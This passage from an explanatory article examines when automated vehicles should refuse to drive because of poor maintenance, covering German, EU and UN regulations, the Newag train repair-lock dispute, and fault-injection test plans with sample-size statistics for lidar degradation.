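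A car whose sensors reach only half as far as its designers assumed may no longer pass the safety test on a fast road, so the self-driving entity would have good reason to build in a refusal triggered by the car's condition. But the Act does not require a car to refuse to operate when a service is overdue, and the detailed requirements depend on secondary legislation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

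### Germany makes the keeper inspect

German law covers upkeep in much more detail. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has required the keeper of a driverless vehicle, normally its owner or fleet operator, to ensure regular maintenance of the systems the automated function needs. The keeper must also provide a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

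A 2022 regulation sets a schedule for meeting the general duty. The keeper must check the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors each day before operation and carry out a full inspection every 90 days, following the manufacturer's manual. A robotaxi depot can do this easily. For a private owner, daily sensor checks would remove much of the convenience of a driverless car, so a private car would probably need a service company or very good automatic checks.

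A German keeper is also strictly liable, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove that the keeper did anything wrong. For vehicles with automated functions, this liability is limited to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident. Strict liability gives even a careful keeper a reason to want a car that detects its own faults.

General German vehicle rules forbid a keeper from allowing a vehicle on the road if the keeper knows, or should know, that it is unfit. Together with the inspection timetable, this comes close to requiring a vehicle to refuse to operate when maintenance is neglected, except that the duty falls on a person. If the keeper of a driverless minibus skips the 90-day inspection, these provisions make the keeper answerable but don't require the minibus to refuse to leave the depot.

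EU product liability law pushes the maker in the same direction. A new directive covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. If a car is defective because it lacks a safety update, and the defect is within the maker's control, the maker can't escape liability by arguing that the car was safe when sold. The directive's introductory text adds that the maker should not be liable on that ground if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. A court can reduce an injured owner's compensation for the owner's own fault, but it can't reduce what the maker of a defective car owes an injured pedestrian because the owner was careless too.

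### What the UN adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve a vehicle type before makers can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has largely the same technical content and suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

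Neither text is worldwide law yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) sets a longer process for Regulation 185, which was still a draft when the notice was issued on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

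The global technical regulation creates no immediate duty for a carmaker or owner in the United States, because it depends on national action. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the relevant agreement is expected to start a process to bring all or part of the text into its own rules. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from a site that summarises UN vehicle papers, the drafters relied less on pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, written safety case and monitoring of cars in service. A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for its intended use. UN News reports that the safety management must cover the system's full life cycle. A maker would therefore find it hard to justify a safety case that assumed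 every owner would replace every sensor cover on time.

Requirement 6.1.4.2 concerns "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". Proposed guidance treats all three as any failure in the system's ability to drive within its operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists what this covers: warnings from other vehicle systems, faults inside the automated system, and faults that trigger no warning signal but that a driver would notice. The last group matters for neglected maintenance because a human driver feels soft brakes or a pulling wheel without a warning light, and under this reading an automated system needs another way to notice them.

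Makers have considerable freedom in how the system responds to a fault it finds. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a June proposal that would have them document the response, which might be redundancy, a fallback or the removal of automated functions. If the system relies on a fallback user and that person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle testing services. The UN texts call this a "mitigated risk condition", which corresponds to the minimal risk condition discussed earlier.

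An older and narrower UN rule is more explicit about the moment before a trip. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, sets a condition trigger for refusal, since the system may switch on only if no failure affects its safety and its self-check gives a positive result. The manufacturer must also provide evidence that wear and ageing won't reduce the sensors below the required performance during the vehicle's life. The Virginia Tech tests with sandblasted covers suggest that this requirement could be hard to meet.

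The published summaries of the 2026 texts don't mention a duty to refuse to operate when maintenance is overdue, and Regulation 157's conditions for switching the system on don't include a service date. A maker that programs its system to refuse when service is overdue is therefore making its own choice and can't tell owners that UN law requires it.

Experts are still working on what happens after a car has stopped. A British paper from September 2026 raises questions about deactivating automated functions after a mitigated risk condition, and another, from October, defines "remote termination" as disabling those functions until someone rescinds the order, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The October paper proposes agreeing on definitions before considering new requirements. For owners, it matters more who may give such an order and what they must do to have it lifted. A guidance document from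 November 2026 may help authorities apply the regulations consistently, but an earlier version stated that guidance can't add requirements (GlobalAutoRegs).

The United States is moving more slowly. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until July 2027. The update may include a chapter on maintenance, fleet operations and continuous safety monitoring. Consumer Reports (2026) warned the agency that without independent review, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise in which the maker alone decides whether its system is safe. Consumer Reports also wants crash reports to include whether a system failure had occurred and whether the car had tried to reach a minimal risk condition. This would help investigators find crashes in which a neglected car should have stopped but didn't.

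### Why a maker might want more refusals

Makers can legitimately refuse trips in badly maintained cars to limit their liability, but they also have a reason unrelated to safety, which is that they earn money from repairs. An owner whose car won't drive can't tell which reason led to the refusal.

Suppose a maker has 100,000 cars on the road, and the single check from the earlier example raises about 29 false alarms per car each year. If one of those 29 leads to a paid workshop visit with a profit of $150, false alarms earn the company $15 million a year. An engineer who cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth would improve the cars but reduce that profit by $13.5 million. Even without planning a fraud, the company may give the engineer less time to fix false alarms than missed faults.

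A subscription that includes maintenance removes one reason for unnecessary refusals but creates a reason for too few. Tesla's mandatory Cybercab subscription, for example, covers routine maintenance, so an extra workshop visit costs Tesla money. This gives Tesla an incentive to set long service intervals and tolerate worn parts. The Cybercab sales contract also allows Tesla to disable a car after an unauthorised resale, but that is a separate issue because a change of owner doesn't affect the car's condition.

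Makers have safety arguments for controlling repairs. A technician who refits a camera two degrees off could cause a fatal crash, and a counterfeit brake part may look identical to a good one. Restricting repairs to the maker's own workshops prevents some of this, but it also raises prices and makes owners travel farther, so some put off maintenance. If a calibration costs $250 at a nearby garage and $600 at a dealer 150 kilometres away, a rule that accepts only the dealer's work may leave more cars with misaligned cameras.

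### The trains that would not start

The best-known accusation of a repair lock concerns the Impuls trains, which the Polish manufacturer Newag built and Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway, runs in Lower Silesia. When the trains were due for a major overhaul, the railway hired SPS, an independent workshop, to do it. In 2022, overhauled trains would not move, although SPS could find nothing wrong with them.

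SPS hired Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz of the security group Dragon Sector. They extracted and analyzed the software from the trains' control computers. In December 2023 they reported that it could disable a train under conditions that had no apparent connection with safety. Some versions locked a train that had stood still for a long time, as trains do during an overhaul. One version contained the map coordinates of workshops, including those of Newag's competitors, and locked a train that spent days at one of them. Other conditions concerned replacement parts. In one train, the software would report a compressor fault after a certain date, regardless of the compressor's state.

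The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that released the lock. A release that required no repair or inspection would have made no sense if the lock were meant to protect passengers from a dangerous train.

Newag denied putting any such locks in its software. It called the accusations defamatory, suggested that someone else could have altered the code and argued that the researchers' interference endangered safety. The accusers' claims call for some caution, because SPS was paying the researchers and competes with Newag for repair contracts. But the researchers reported finding locks in trains belonging to several operators, which tampering at one workshop would not easily explain. Although the code can show what a train would do, it isn't enough to prove who ordered that behavior or why.

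Newag sued SPS and the researchers. Its claims included copyright infringement and unfair competition, and a Warsaw court held a first hearing in August 2024. Polish prosecutors and the competition authority opened their own inquiries. The disputes were still unresolved at the end of 2024, when the researchers gave a public talk about them. Courts may have ruled since then, so it's worth checking before relying on the case.

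A repair lock can also harm safety. It gives operators a reason to distrust real warnings, as the F-35's false alerts do. Outsiders paid to remove the lock may also remove protections that keep the system safe.

### Access to repairs

Besides easing derates, the EPA tried in 2026 to make diesel machines easier for their owners to repair. Some manufacturers had treated the Clean Air Act as a reason to keep repair tools from owners. In February guidance for tractors and other off-road machines, the EPA said the Act instead supports owners' ability to make their own repairs.

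In July it extended the principle to all vehicles and equipment. Manufacturers must give owners, on reasonable terms, the same service and repair information they give their own branded service centres, including information on exhaust fluid systems. The guidance doesn't require them to disclose software code, proprietary designs or other confidential business information that the Act already protects.

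Because of that exception, a farmer may receive the procedure for replacing a sensor but still be unable to fix a machine if the final step requires software that the maker does not share. The guidance is also a poor basis for demanding lidar calibration data, because it interprets a law about air pollution. Since it explains existing duties, owners will benefit only if EPA or a court enforces them.

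European law has gone further for cars. EU type-approval rules require makers to give independent workshops access to diagnostic and repair information. FCA Italy, then the maker of Fiat cars, had put a security gateway between workshops and its vehicles' diagnostic data, and two repair chains objected that they had to register, log in and connect through FCA's server. One was a windscreen specialist, which needs this access because replacing the glass often means recalibrating the camera behind it. In October 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that FCA could not add such conditions to those in EU law, even though it had introduced the gateway for cybersecurity.

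### Tests for a repair lock

Five tests can help an owner, regulator or court to distinguish a refusal that protects people from one that protects repair income.

The maker should be able to state the hazard, including who could get hurt and how. For example, a car might hit someone because its lidar detects obstacles only up to 60 metres away, while the car needs about 100 metres to stop from the road's speed. Saying that a part is not genuine only tells the owner about who sold it, unless the maker also explains what a substitute might do wrong.

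The manual should state the measurement or date that triggers a refusal, so that owners can anticipate it and outsiders can check it. If the trigger is a date, the maker should also publish the rate of hidden faults used to set it. The criterion should also relate to the car's condition. A rule that a car will refuse to move after a rival repairs it is a repair lock, even if the maker publishes the rule.

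The owner should be able to read the fault message without a dealer's tool, and it should name the part, the measured problem and the repair. If the message is only "Service required", the owner can't compare prices or notice that the same healthy part has raised three alarms.

**A car should return to service after any competent repair.** It should test the repair and start operating again if the repair passes. A new lidar cover should have to meet the same optical standard whether the maker, a local garage or the owner fitted it. When the car can't test a repair, as with some work on brakes or steering, the maker can reasonably demand proof from a qualified workshop, provided that any workshop can qualify on equal terms.

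An owner who believes the car is fit to drive needs to be able to appeal to someone other than the maker. Vehicle inspectors are the obvious candidates. A text from the Council of the EU on roadworthiness tests includes checks for damaged or ageing parts, valid software versions and failure indicators, which would give inspectors much of what they need to decide. The appeal has to be quick, because a household with one car can't wait two months. A demonstrably dangerous car should stay off the road during the appeal.

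| Test | Speed limit for the scratched lidar | The workshop lock that Dragon Sector described |
|---|---|---|
| Stated hazard | The car can't see far enough to stop | None |
| Published criterion | Measured range against stopping distance | Hidden in the software |
| Readable code | Names the lidar, its range and the repair | Nothing that told the operator about the lock |
| Release | When the range test passes, whoever did the work | A secret sequence of button presses |
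| Appeal | An inspector can repeat the measurement | No known route |

The fourth test, whether any competent garage can clear the refusal, is the hardest to fake. A company that wants repair income can invent a hazard, publish a strict limit and display a clear code, but it gains little if the owner can take the repair to the cheapest competent garage. If the refusal is genuinely about safety, this freedom does no harm, because repairing the fault removes the danger.

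Software updates need slightly different treatment because usually only the maker can write and digitally sign them, so no rival workshop can supply them. In that case, the maker should provide safety updates free for the car's expected life and keep them separate from other changes. If the hospital car's late update also raised the subscription price or removed a feature, the owner would have had a reason to postpone it that had nothing to do with neglect, and refusing to drive without it would pressure the owner to accept the new terms.

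## How to test refusals

A car can refuse to drive at the wrong time even if the refusal is based on a published limit and ends after any competent repair. To find out how often that happens, a test team has to use fault injection, which means damaging a car on purpose, commanding it to drive and comparing what it does with what it should have done.

Teams can test refusals by creating faults deliberately, which is called fault injection, because waiting for natural faults would take too long. If a car is impaired at 1 percent of starts, a team needs about 30,000 starts to collect 300 impaired ones, which would take about 20 years with one car that starts four times a day. Proving safety through ordinary driving would take even longer. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) cites an estimate of 11 billion miles for 95 percent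 confidence, and developers would have to repeat similar driving after changing the system. Fault injection is quicker, but it can't show how often owners let such faults develop.

### Write the answers first

For each impairment and severity, the team should write down the expected response before testing starts, because an engineer who has just watched a car drive at 40 kilometres an hour can easily decide that 40 was about right. The expected responses should come from the stopping distances and the refusal threshold, preferably worked out by people who didn't build the monitor.

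The team has to rate the severity of damage by what the car can still do. "Ten passes with a sandblaster" is a poor label because heavier damage doesn't always weaken a sensor more, as the Virginia Tech tests showed. The team can instead place a dark board at measured distances and record how far away the lidar still detects it through each damaged cover. This measurement must not come from the car's self-diagnosis, because that is what the team is testing.

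### Software, bench and track

The cheapest trials use recorded drives. Possenti and colleagues released a free toolkit of 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) that alter recorded data to imitate fault symptoms. Each routine has four severity levels and labels every altered frame with the type of fault, the part affected and the severity. The toolkit can also insert faults in bursts, which a second team can reproduce to compare another monitor on identical data.

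A recording can't respond to the software's driving, so the lorry ahead keeps getting closer even if the software brakes. A simulator solves this. Among the tools that Possenti and colleagues review, AVFI inserts faults into simulated sensors, neural networks and computers, and DriveFI searches for the faults that most damage safety, so that testers don't waste runs on harmless ones. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes inserting false perceptions directly, regardless of which component might cause them. This tests the driving response well but bypasses the self-diagnosis that should find the faulty component.

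In a bench test, the car's real computer and sensors receive artificial signals in a laboratory. Engineers can cut the lidar's power, delay camera frames by half a second or heat the processor until it slows down, all of which would be dangerous in traffic. They can also age parts with heat and vibration.

The team uses track tests to check whether the earlier imitations of faults were realistic. It fits real scratched covers and worn tyres, turns a camera by one degree with a thin wedge behind its bracket, and drives towards soft targets. A car without pedals needs a remote emergency stop that doesn't depend on its main computer. If the real covers affect the lidar differently from the software routine that imitates them, the team should correct the routine and repeat the software trials.

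Complete failures are the easiest faults to insert and usually the easiest to detect, so the team also needs to insert gradual ones. A lidar whose range falls from 120 metres to 60 over two years loses just under 3 percent of its range each month, and a monitor that resets its baseline monthly won't detect so small a change. The team can replay the two years in software in a few hours, with the monitor's monthly resets switched on.

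Tests for neglect also need to combine faults. With four levels of lidar range, four camera angles, and either current or outdated software, the hospital car has 32 combinations, so a team can test them all. Ten components with four levels each have more than a million combinations. The team can still test every pair of levels from different components in a few dozen runs, then add combinations that a single habit would produce, such as scratches on every sensor cover from the same ice scraper.

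Testers will find little research to help them with this. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier work gave little attention to combined faults. One framework, FADE, combined faults only when the same environmental condition caused them. Public datasets of difficult driving mostly cover weather. The new toolkit covers ageing, calibration and combined faults, but its published examples only show how the data change and don't test whether any monitor would detect the change.

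### Healthy cars too

A car that refused every trip would pass a test that included only faulty cars. The team therefore has to mix in trips by cars without faults, in random order, and some of these should be difficult. Frost, low sun and an empty car park at night can all make a working sensor look faulty. The team should also include well-maintained old cars and cars that are overdue for service but have no faults.

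The team must report errors on healthy and impaired cars separately. *Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems*, a US university project from Safe-D, reports 70 percent accuracy in simulation, but that figure alone doesn't separate missed faults from false alarms. If only 1 percent of starts are impaired, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99 percent accurate.

| Measure | How to count it |
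|---|---|
| Missed faults | Share of impaired trials in which self-diagnosis reports nothing |
| False refusals | Share of healthy starts that the car refuses |
| Response time | Seconds from the moment the car becomes unfit for what it is doing until it responds |
| Distance travelled | Metres the car covers in that time |
| Correct choice | Share of trials in which the car continues, warns, restricts itself, refuses or stops as the written answer requires |
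| Recovery | Share of repaired cars that return to normal, and share of unrepaired cars that stay restricted |
| Override behaviour | Share of overrides that keep their limits, expire on time and leave a record |

For a gradual fault, the team should measure response time from when the fault makes driving unsafe, not from the first scratch. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 105 metres to stop, so timing should start when the reference range drops below 105 metres. If the car then takes five seconds to respond, it travels 139 metres in that time. If it never responds, the team should record a response time longer than the trial. Leaving those trials out of the average would make a monitor that misses the hardest faults look faster than it is.

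Tests should also count choices that were too cautious separately from those that were too permissive, because their consequences differ. If a car should have slowed down, refusing to drive may strand its owner, while only giving a warning may lead it to hit someone.

### How many trials

Suppose a car misses a share p of faults. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

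p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a car misses no faults in 300 trials, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 1 percent. The true rate could be zero, but a car that missed more than 1 percent of faults would have less than a 5 percent chance of catching all 300. The same formula works for false refusals.

| Result | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| No misses in 300 impaired trials | 1.0% |
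| One miss in 300 | 1.6% |
| Two misses in 300 | 2.1% |
| One miss in 473 | 1.0% |
| No false refusals in 3,000 healthy starts | 0.1% |
| One false refusal in 3,000 | 0.16% |

Healthy starts need the larger sample because they are much more common. Even with a false refusal rate of 0.1 percent, an owner who starts the car four times a day would face about three false refusals every two years. To show that this owner would face no more than one false refusal a year, the team needs about 4,400 healthy starts without a refusal.

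A single miss raises the limit by more than half, and the team would have needed 473 trials to keep it at 1 percent. The team can't extend the test to 473 trials after seeing the miss, because a car that misses 1 percent of faults would pass about 7.5 percent of the time with that second chance, compared with 5 percent in the original test. The team should choose the number of trials and the permitted misses in advance. If it changes the monitor after a miss, it also needs new trials, with damaged covers that the engineers haven't used to tune the new version.

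All these figures assume independent trials. Suppose the team makes 30 scratched covers and drives each one ten times. If a monitor that detects a cover once always detects it again, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent trials, and a perfect score gives an upper limit of 9.5 percent. Repeats usually add some evidence, because the light and the traffic change. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the limit is 5.3 percent. Replaying one simulated scratch 10,000 times adds almost no evidence.

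Healthy starts also need to be sampled in varied conditions. A hundred test cars can produce 3,000 starts in about a week, but the weather that week may be mild and dry. Spreading the starts over a year takes little extra effort and includes frost, pollen and low winter sun. The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample, so testing 300 scratched covers doesn't show how the system handles muddy ones.

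### A test plan for the scratched cover

This plan is for the hospital car's lidar and assumes a one-second reaction time, braking at 5 metres per second squared and a monitor that may be wrong by 10 metres. The team damages lidar covers with ice scrapers, gravel and car-wash brushes, then uses the dark board to measure the lidar's range through each cover and sorts the covers by range.

| Condition | Range | Expected response | Trials |
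|---|---|---|---|
| New cover, maintenance up to date | 120 m | Drive normally | 2,400 starts |
| New cover, inspection overdue | 120 m | Drive normally and warn | 600 starts |
| Light damage | 100 m | Warn and keep to 90 km/h | 100 covers |
| Heavy damage | 60 m | City streets, at most 50 km/h | 100 covers |
| Severe damage | 25 m | Refuse to start | 100 covers |
| Heavy damage and a camera turned by one degree | 60 m | Refuse to start | 30 covers |
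| A shutter drops a severely damaged panel over the lidar at 100 km/h | 120 m to 25 m | Slow at once and stop in the safest place within reach | 30 runs |

With severe damage, the lidar is reliable only to 15 metres, so the car couldn't safely exceed 30 kilometres an hour, which is too slow for an ordinary trip. The camera is included because a car with reduced lidar range may depend on it to detect more distant traffic.

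| Measure | To pass |
|---|---|
| Missed faults | None in the 300 trials with damaged covers alone |
| False refusals | None in the 3,000 healthy starts |
| Time and distance | Responds before leaving the driveway, or within 2 km and before any fast road; slows within 2 seconds, or 56 metres, after the shutter drops |
| Correct choice | Never milder than the written answer, and stricter on no more than 5 of the 200 lightly or heavily damaged covers |
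| Recovery | Returns to full speed after all 30 cover replacements, 15 by the maker and 15 by local garages; stays restricted after 30 restarts with a damaged cover |
| Override | With heavy damage, allows one emergency trip at up to 50 km/h, then requires approval; allows none with failed brakes |

The 300 covers together give an upper limit of 1 percent, but each severity has only 100 covers, so its limit is about 3 percent. A maker that cares most about heavy damage, because the car still drives with it, should test 300 heavily damaged covers.

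In a hypothetical failure, cover 212 has a reference range of 58 metres, so the car should keep to city streets. Instead, the car reports no fault, joins the fast section of the track and reaches 100 kilometres an hour before the safety team stops it.

The team reads the logs in the order the car used the data. The lidar returned far fewer points than normal, so the damage did affect the sensor data. But the monitor estimated the range at 117 metres. The fast road would have been safe with that range, so the route planner worked correctly and the error was in the monitor's estimate. The team finds that the most distant returns all came from road signs, which reflect light straight back to the sensor. The car could still detect a sign at 117 metres but not a person in a dark coat at 60 metres.

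To check this explanation, the team covers the signs and repeats the run, and the estimate falls to 61 metres. The engineers then change the monitor to estimate range from dull surfaces only. Lowering the alarm threshold would have caused false alarms without correcting the measurement. They start the test again with 300 new covers, because the earlier results apply only to the old software.

### Put owners in the test

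A car can respond correctly to every scratched cover and still fail if its owner doesn't know what to do next. The test should therefore include ordinary owners, some of them old, hurried or reading a second language. After seeing the car's message, each should be able to say what is wrong, which trips the car will still make and how to get it repaired. Some should get the message in a simulated emergency, where they have to find the override or call an ambulance.

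Understanding the message doesn't guarantee a repair, so the team should also study owners using their own cars for several months. Borrowed cars are a poor substitute because few people bother to disable a warning in a car they will soon return. For example, 60 percent of owners might replace the cover within a month after the current message, and the maker might hope to raise this to 75 percent with a clearer one. It would then need about 150 owners in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. A clearer message may make no difference if the main cause of delay is a three-week wait for the part.

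Some participants should try to defeat the check. The maker could pay a few mechanics and inventive owners to get a restricted car back on the fast road without replacing the cover. They might disconnect the battery, copy a service record from another car or claim an emergency every morning. Someone will probably polish the cover. If that restores the reference range to 120 metres, the car should accept it as a repair. If polishing only increases the reflections from road signs, the team has found another missed fault.

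### After the sale

Approval tests mostly use cars in good condition. *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles During their Operation* (2023), from IAMTS, an international alliance of vehicle-testing bodies, argues that compliance testing throughout a vehicle's life must expand because automated systems are sensitive to the condition of the vehicle and its sensors.

The maker can start by auditing a random sample of refused trips. An independent workshop should measure each car before anyone repairs or cleans it. Auditing only complaints would bias the sample, since an owner whose taxi came quickly may never complain. The auditor should also ask what each owner did instead, such as waiting for an ambulance, taking a taxi or driving an old car. The answers show how much harm refusals do, which the designers could only estimate.

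These audits can't find missed faults, because a car with a missed fault doesn't refuse to operate. To find them, the maker has to inspect a large random sample of cars that raised no alarm. In the earlier example, the checks caught 90 percent of impairments, and only about 0.1 percent of starts without an alarm were impaired. If the same share holds for cars, an inspector who examines 300 cars that raised no alarm will probably find none impaired. That result shows only that fewer than 1 percent of such cars are impaired, which could be true even if the monitor missed most faults, since only 1 percent of all cars were impaired to begin with.

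Inspecting more of the cars with overdue maintenance helps the maker find missed faults. If 10 percent of these cars are impaired and the monitor performs as before, about 1.1 percent of the ones it does not flag have a missed fault. The maker would then find about 11 missed faults by inspecting a thousand of them, compared with one in a thousand ordinary unflagged cars. The maker must weight the results afterwards, or the whole fleet will look worse than it is.

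Regular roadworthiness tests could supply some of these inspections. A European Commission proposal (Council of the EU) would add electronic safety systems to the areas that inspectors cover. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) already require that an inspector can check the failure warning and the integrity of the software. But a working warning light doesn't show that the car would detect a scratched cover, so the inspector also needs a board at a known distance to test this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the approval rules in March 2026, so makers should check the current wording.

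The required records may also omit refusals. The 2022 text lists events that the system must record whenever it is active, including failures, emergency manoeuvres and stops. If the car refuses to switch the system on, the system may never become active, so the maker needs a separate log of refusals. An August 2026 proposal for UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, concerns reports of lost redundancy, hardware failures and degraded computing that compromise driving, but a false refusal by a car in good condition fits none of these categories.

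Every software update can change the monitor, so the maker should first run the new version on its whole library of recorded faults and healthy drives, then on a small track sample, before releasing it to a few cars. A thousand cars with the earlier alarm rate of 2.88 percent would raise about 115 alarms a day. If that number drops to 60 after an update, the update may have removed false alarms or made the monitor miss real faults. The maker can't tell which from the daily count, but can tell from the tests on recorded faults if the library includes gradual wear.

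Changes in driving behaviour may give earlier warning of some faults that a car's self-diagnosis misses. For example, a car that starts following more closely or braking later than it did when new may have a sensor problem. A European Commission presentation reports tests of warning measures on records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving fairly well. Given a random crash and a random sample of normal driving, it would rank the crash as riskier about 88 percent of the time. The tests don't show that driving behaviour can reveal a worn lidar, which would need a separate trial. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a European project called CERTAIN is developing a method for detecting early when a system's responses depart from those expected of the approved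 version.

### What official assessments test

The EU's 2022 text comes close to the procedure described here. The approval authority must check how the system reacts to a fault in any individual unit, using artificial signals that imitate an internal failure. The maker's safety analysis must cover lack of maintenance, misunderstandings by occupants and deliberate tampering, and the maker must have a process for managing wear, especially in sensors. The authority may also test any of the performance requirements. But the fault test covers one unit at a time, and lack of maintenance is part of the safety analysis rather than that test, so a car could pass the fault test without anyone testing a scratched cover and a misaligned camera together.

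Under UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, much of the evidence comes from the maker's own tests. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. An assessor then runs confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance would allow these tests to be virtual and to take place inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, and the assessor could also ask for more scenarios.

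Under an August 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the maker repeats the assessor's tests if the car appears to fail. The maker develops a remedy if the results match, and discusses the difference with the assessor if they don't. If the test used a worn part, the assessor should send the maker that part, because the car might pass with a different scratched cover and the maker might wrongly conclude that the assessor had made a mistake.

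Some of the assessment is unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper from September 2026 identified requirements in the regulation with no specific provision for assessing them, and raised the question of whether to align, simplify or even remove the assessment section. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the November guidance document covers failure situations, test environments and monitoring after sale. The UN forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Makers and assessors could use the time before then to agree on a set of worn parts for testing, since a simulation of ageing is credible only if someone has compared it with aged parts.

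The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association limits its evaluation to events that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Neglect seems to qualify, because it is easy to foresee that an owner might not replace a scratched sensor cover, and the car could prevent the resulting crash by slowing down. But its worked sensor scenarios mostly cover conditions like raindrops in front of a lidar, glare in a camera and radar reflections from the road, which affect new sensors as well as old ones.

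The Japanese framework also excludes the "pre-critical" condition, in which something has gone wrong but has not yet led to a hazard, such as when a lorry ahead has a load that looks likely to fall. The association considers uniform tests inappropriate at that stage and leaves it to competition between makers. A parked car with a scratched lidar fits the same description. The framework would cover the car once it failed to detect a pedestrian in time, but probably not the earlier decision in the driveway about whether to drive, when a refusal does the least harm.
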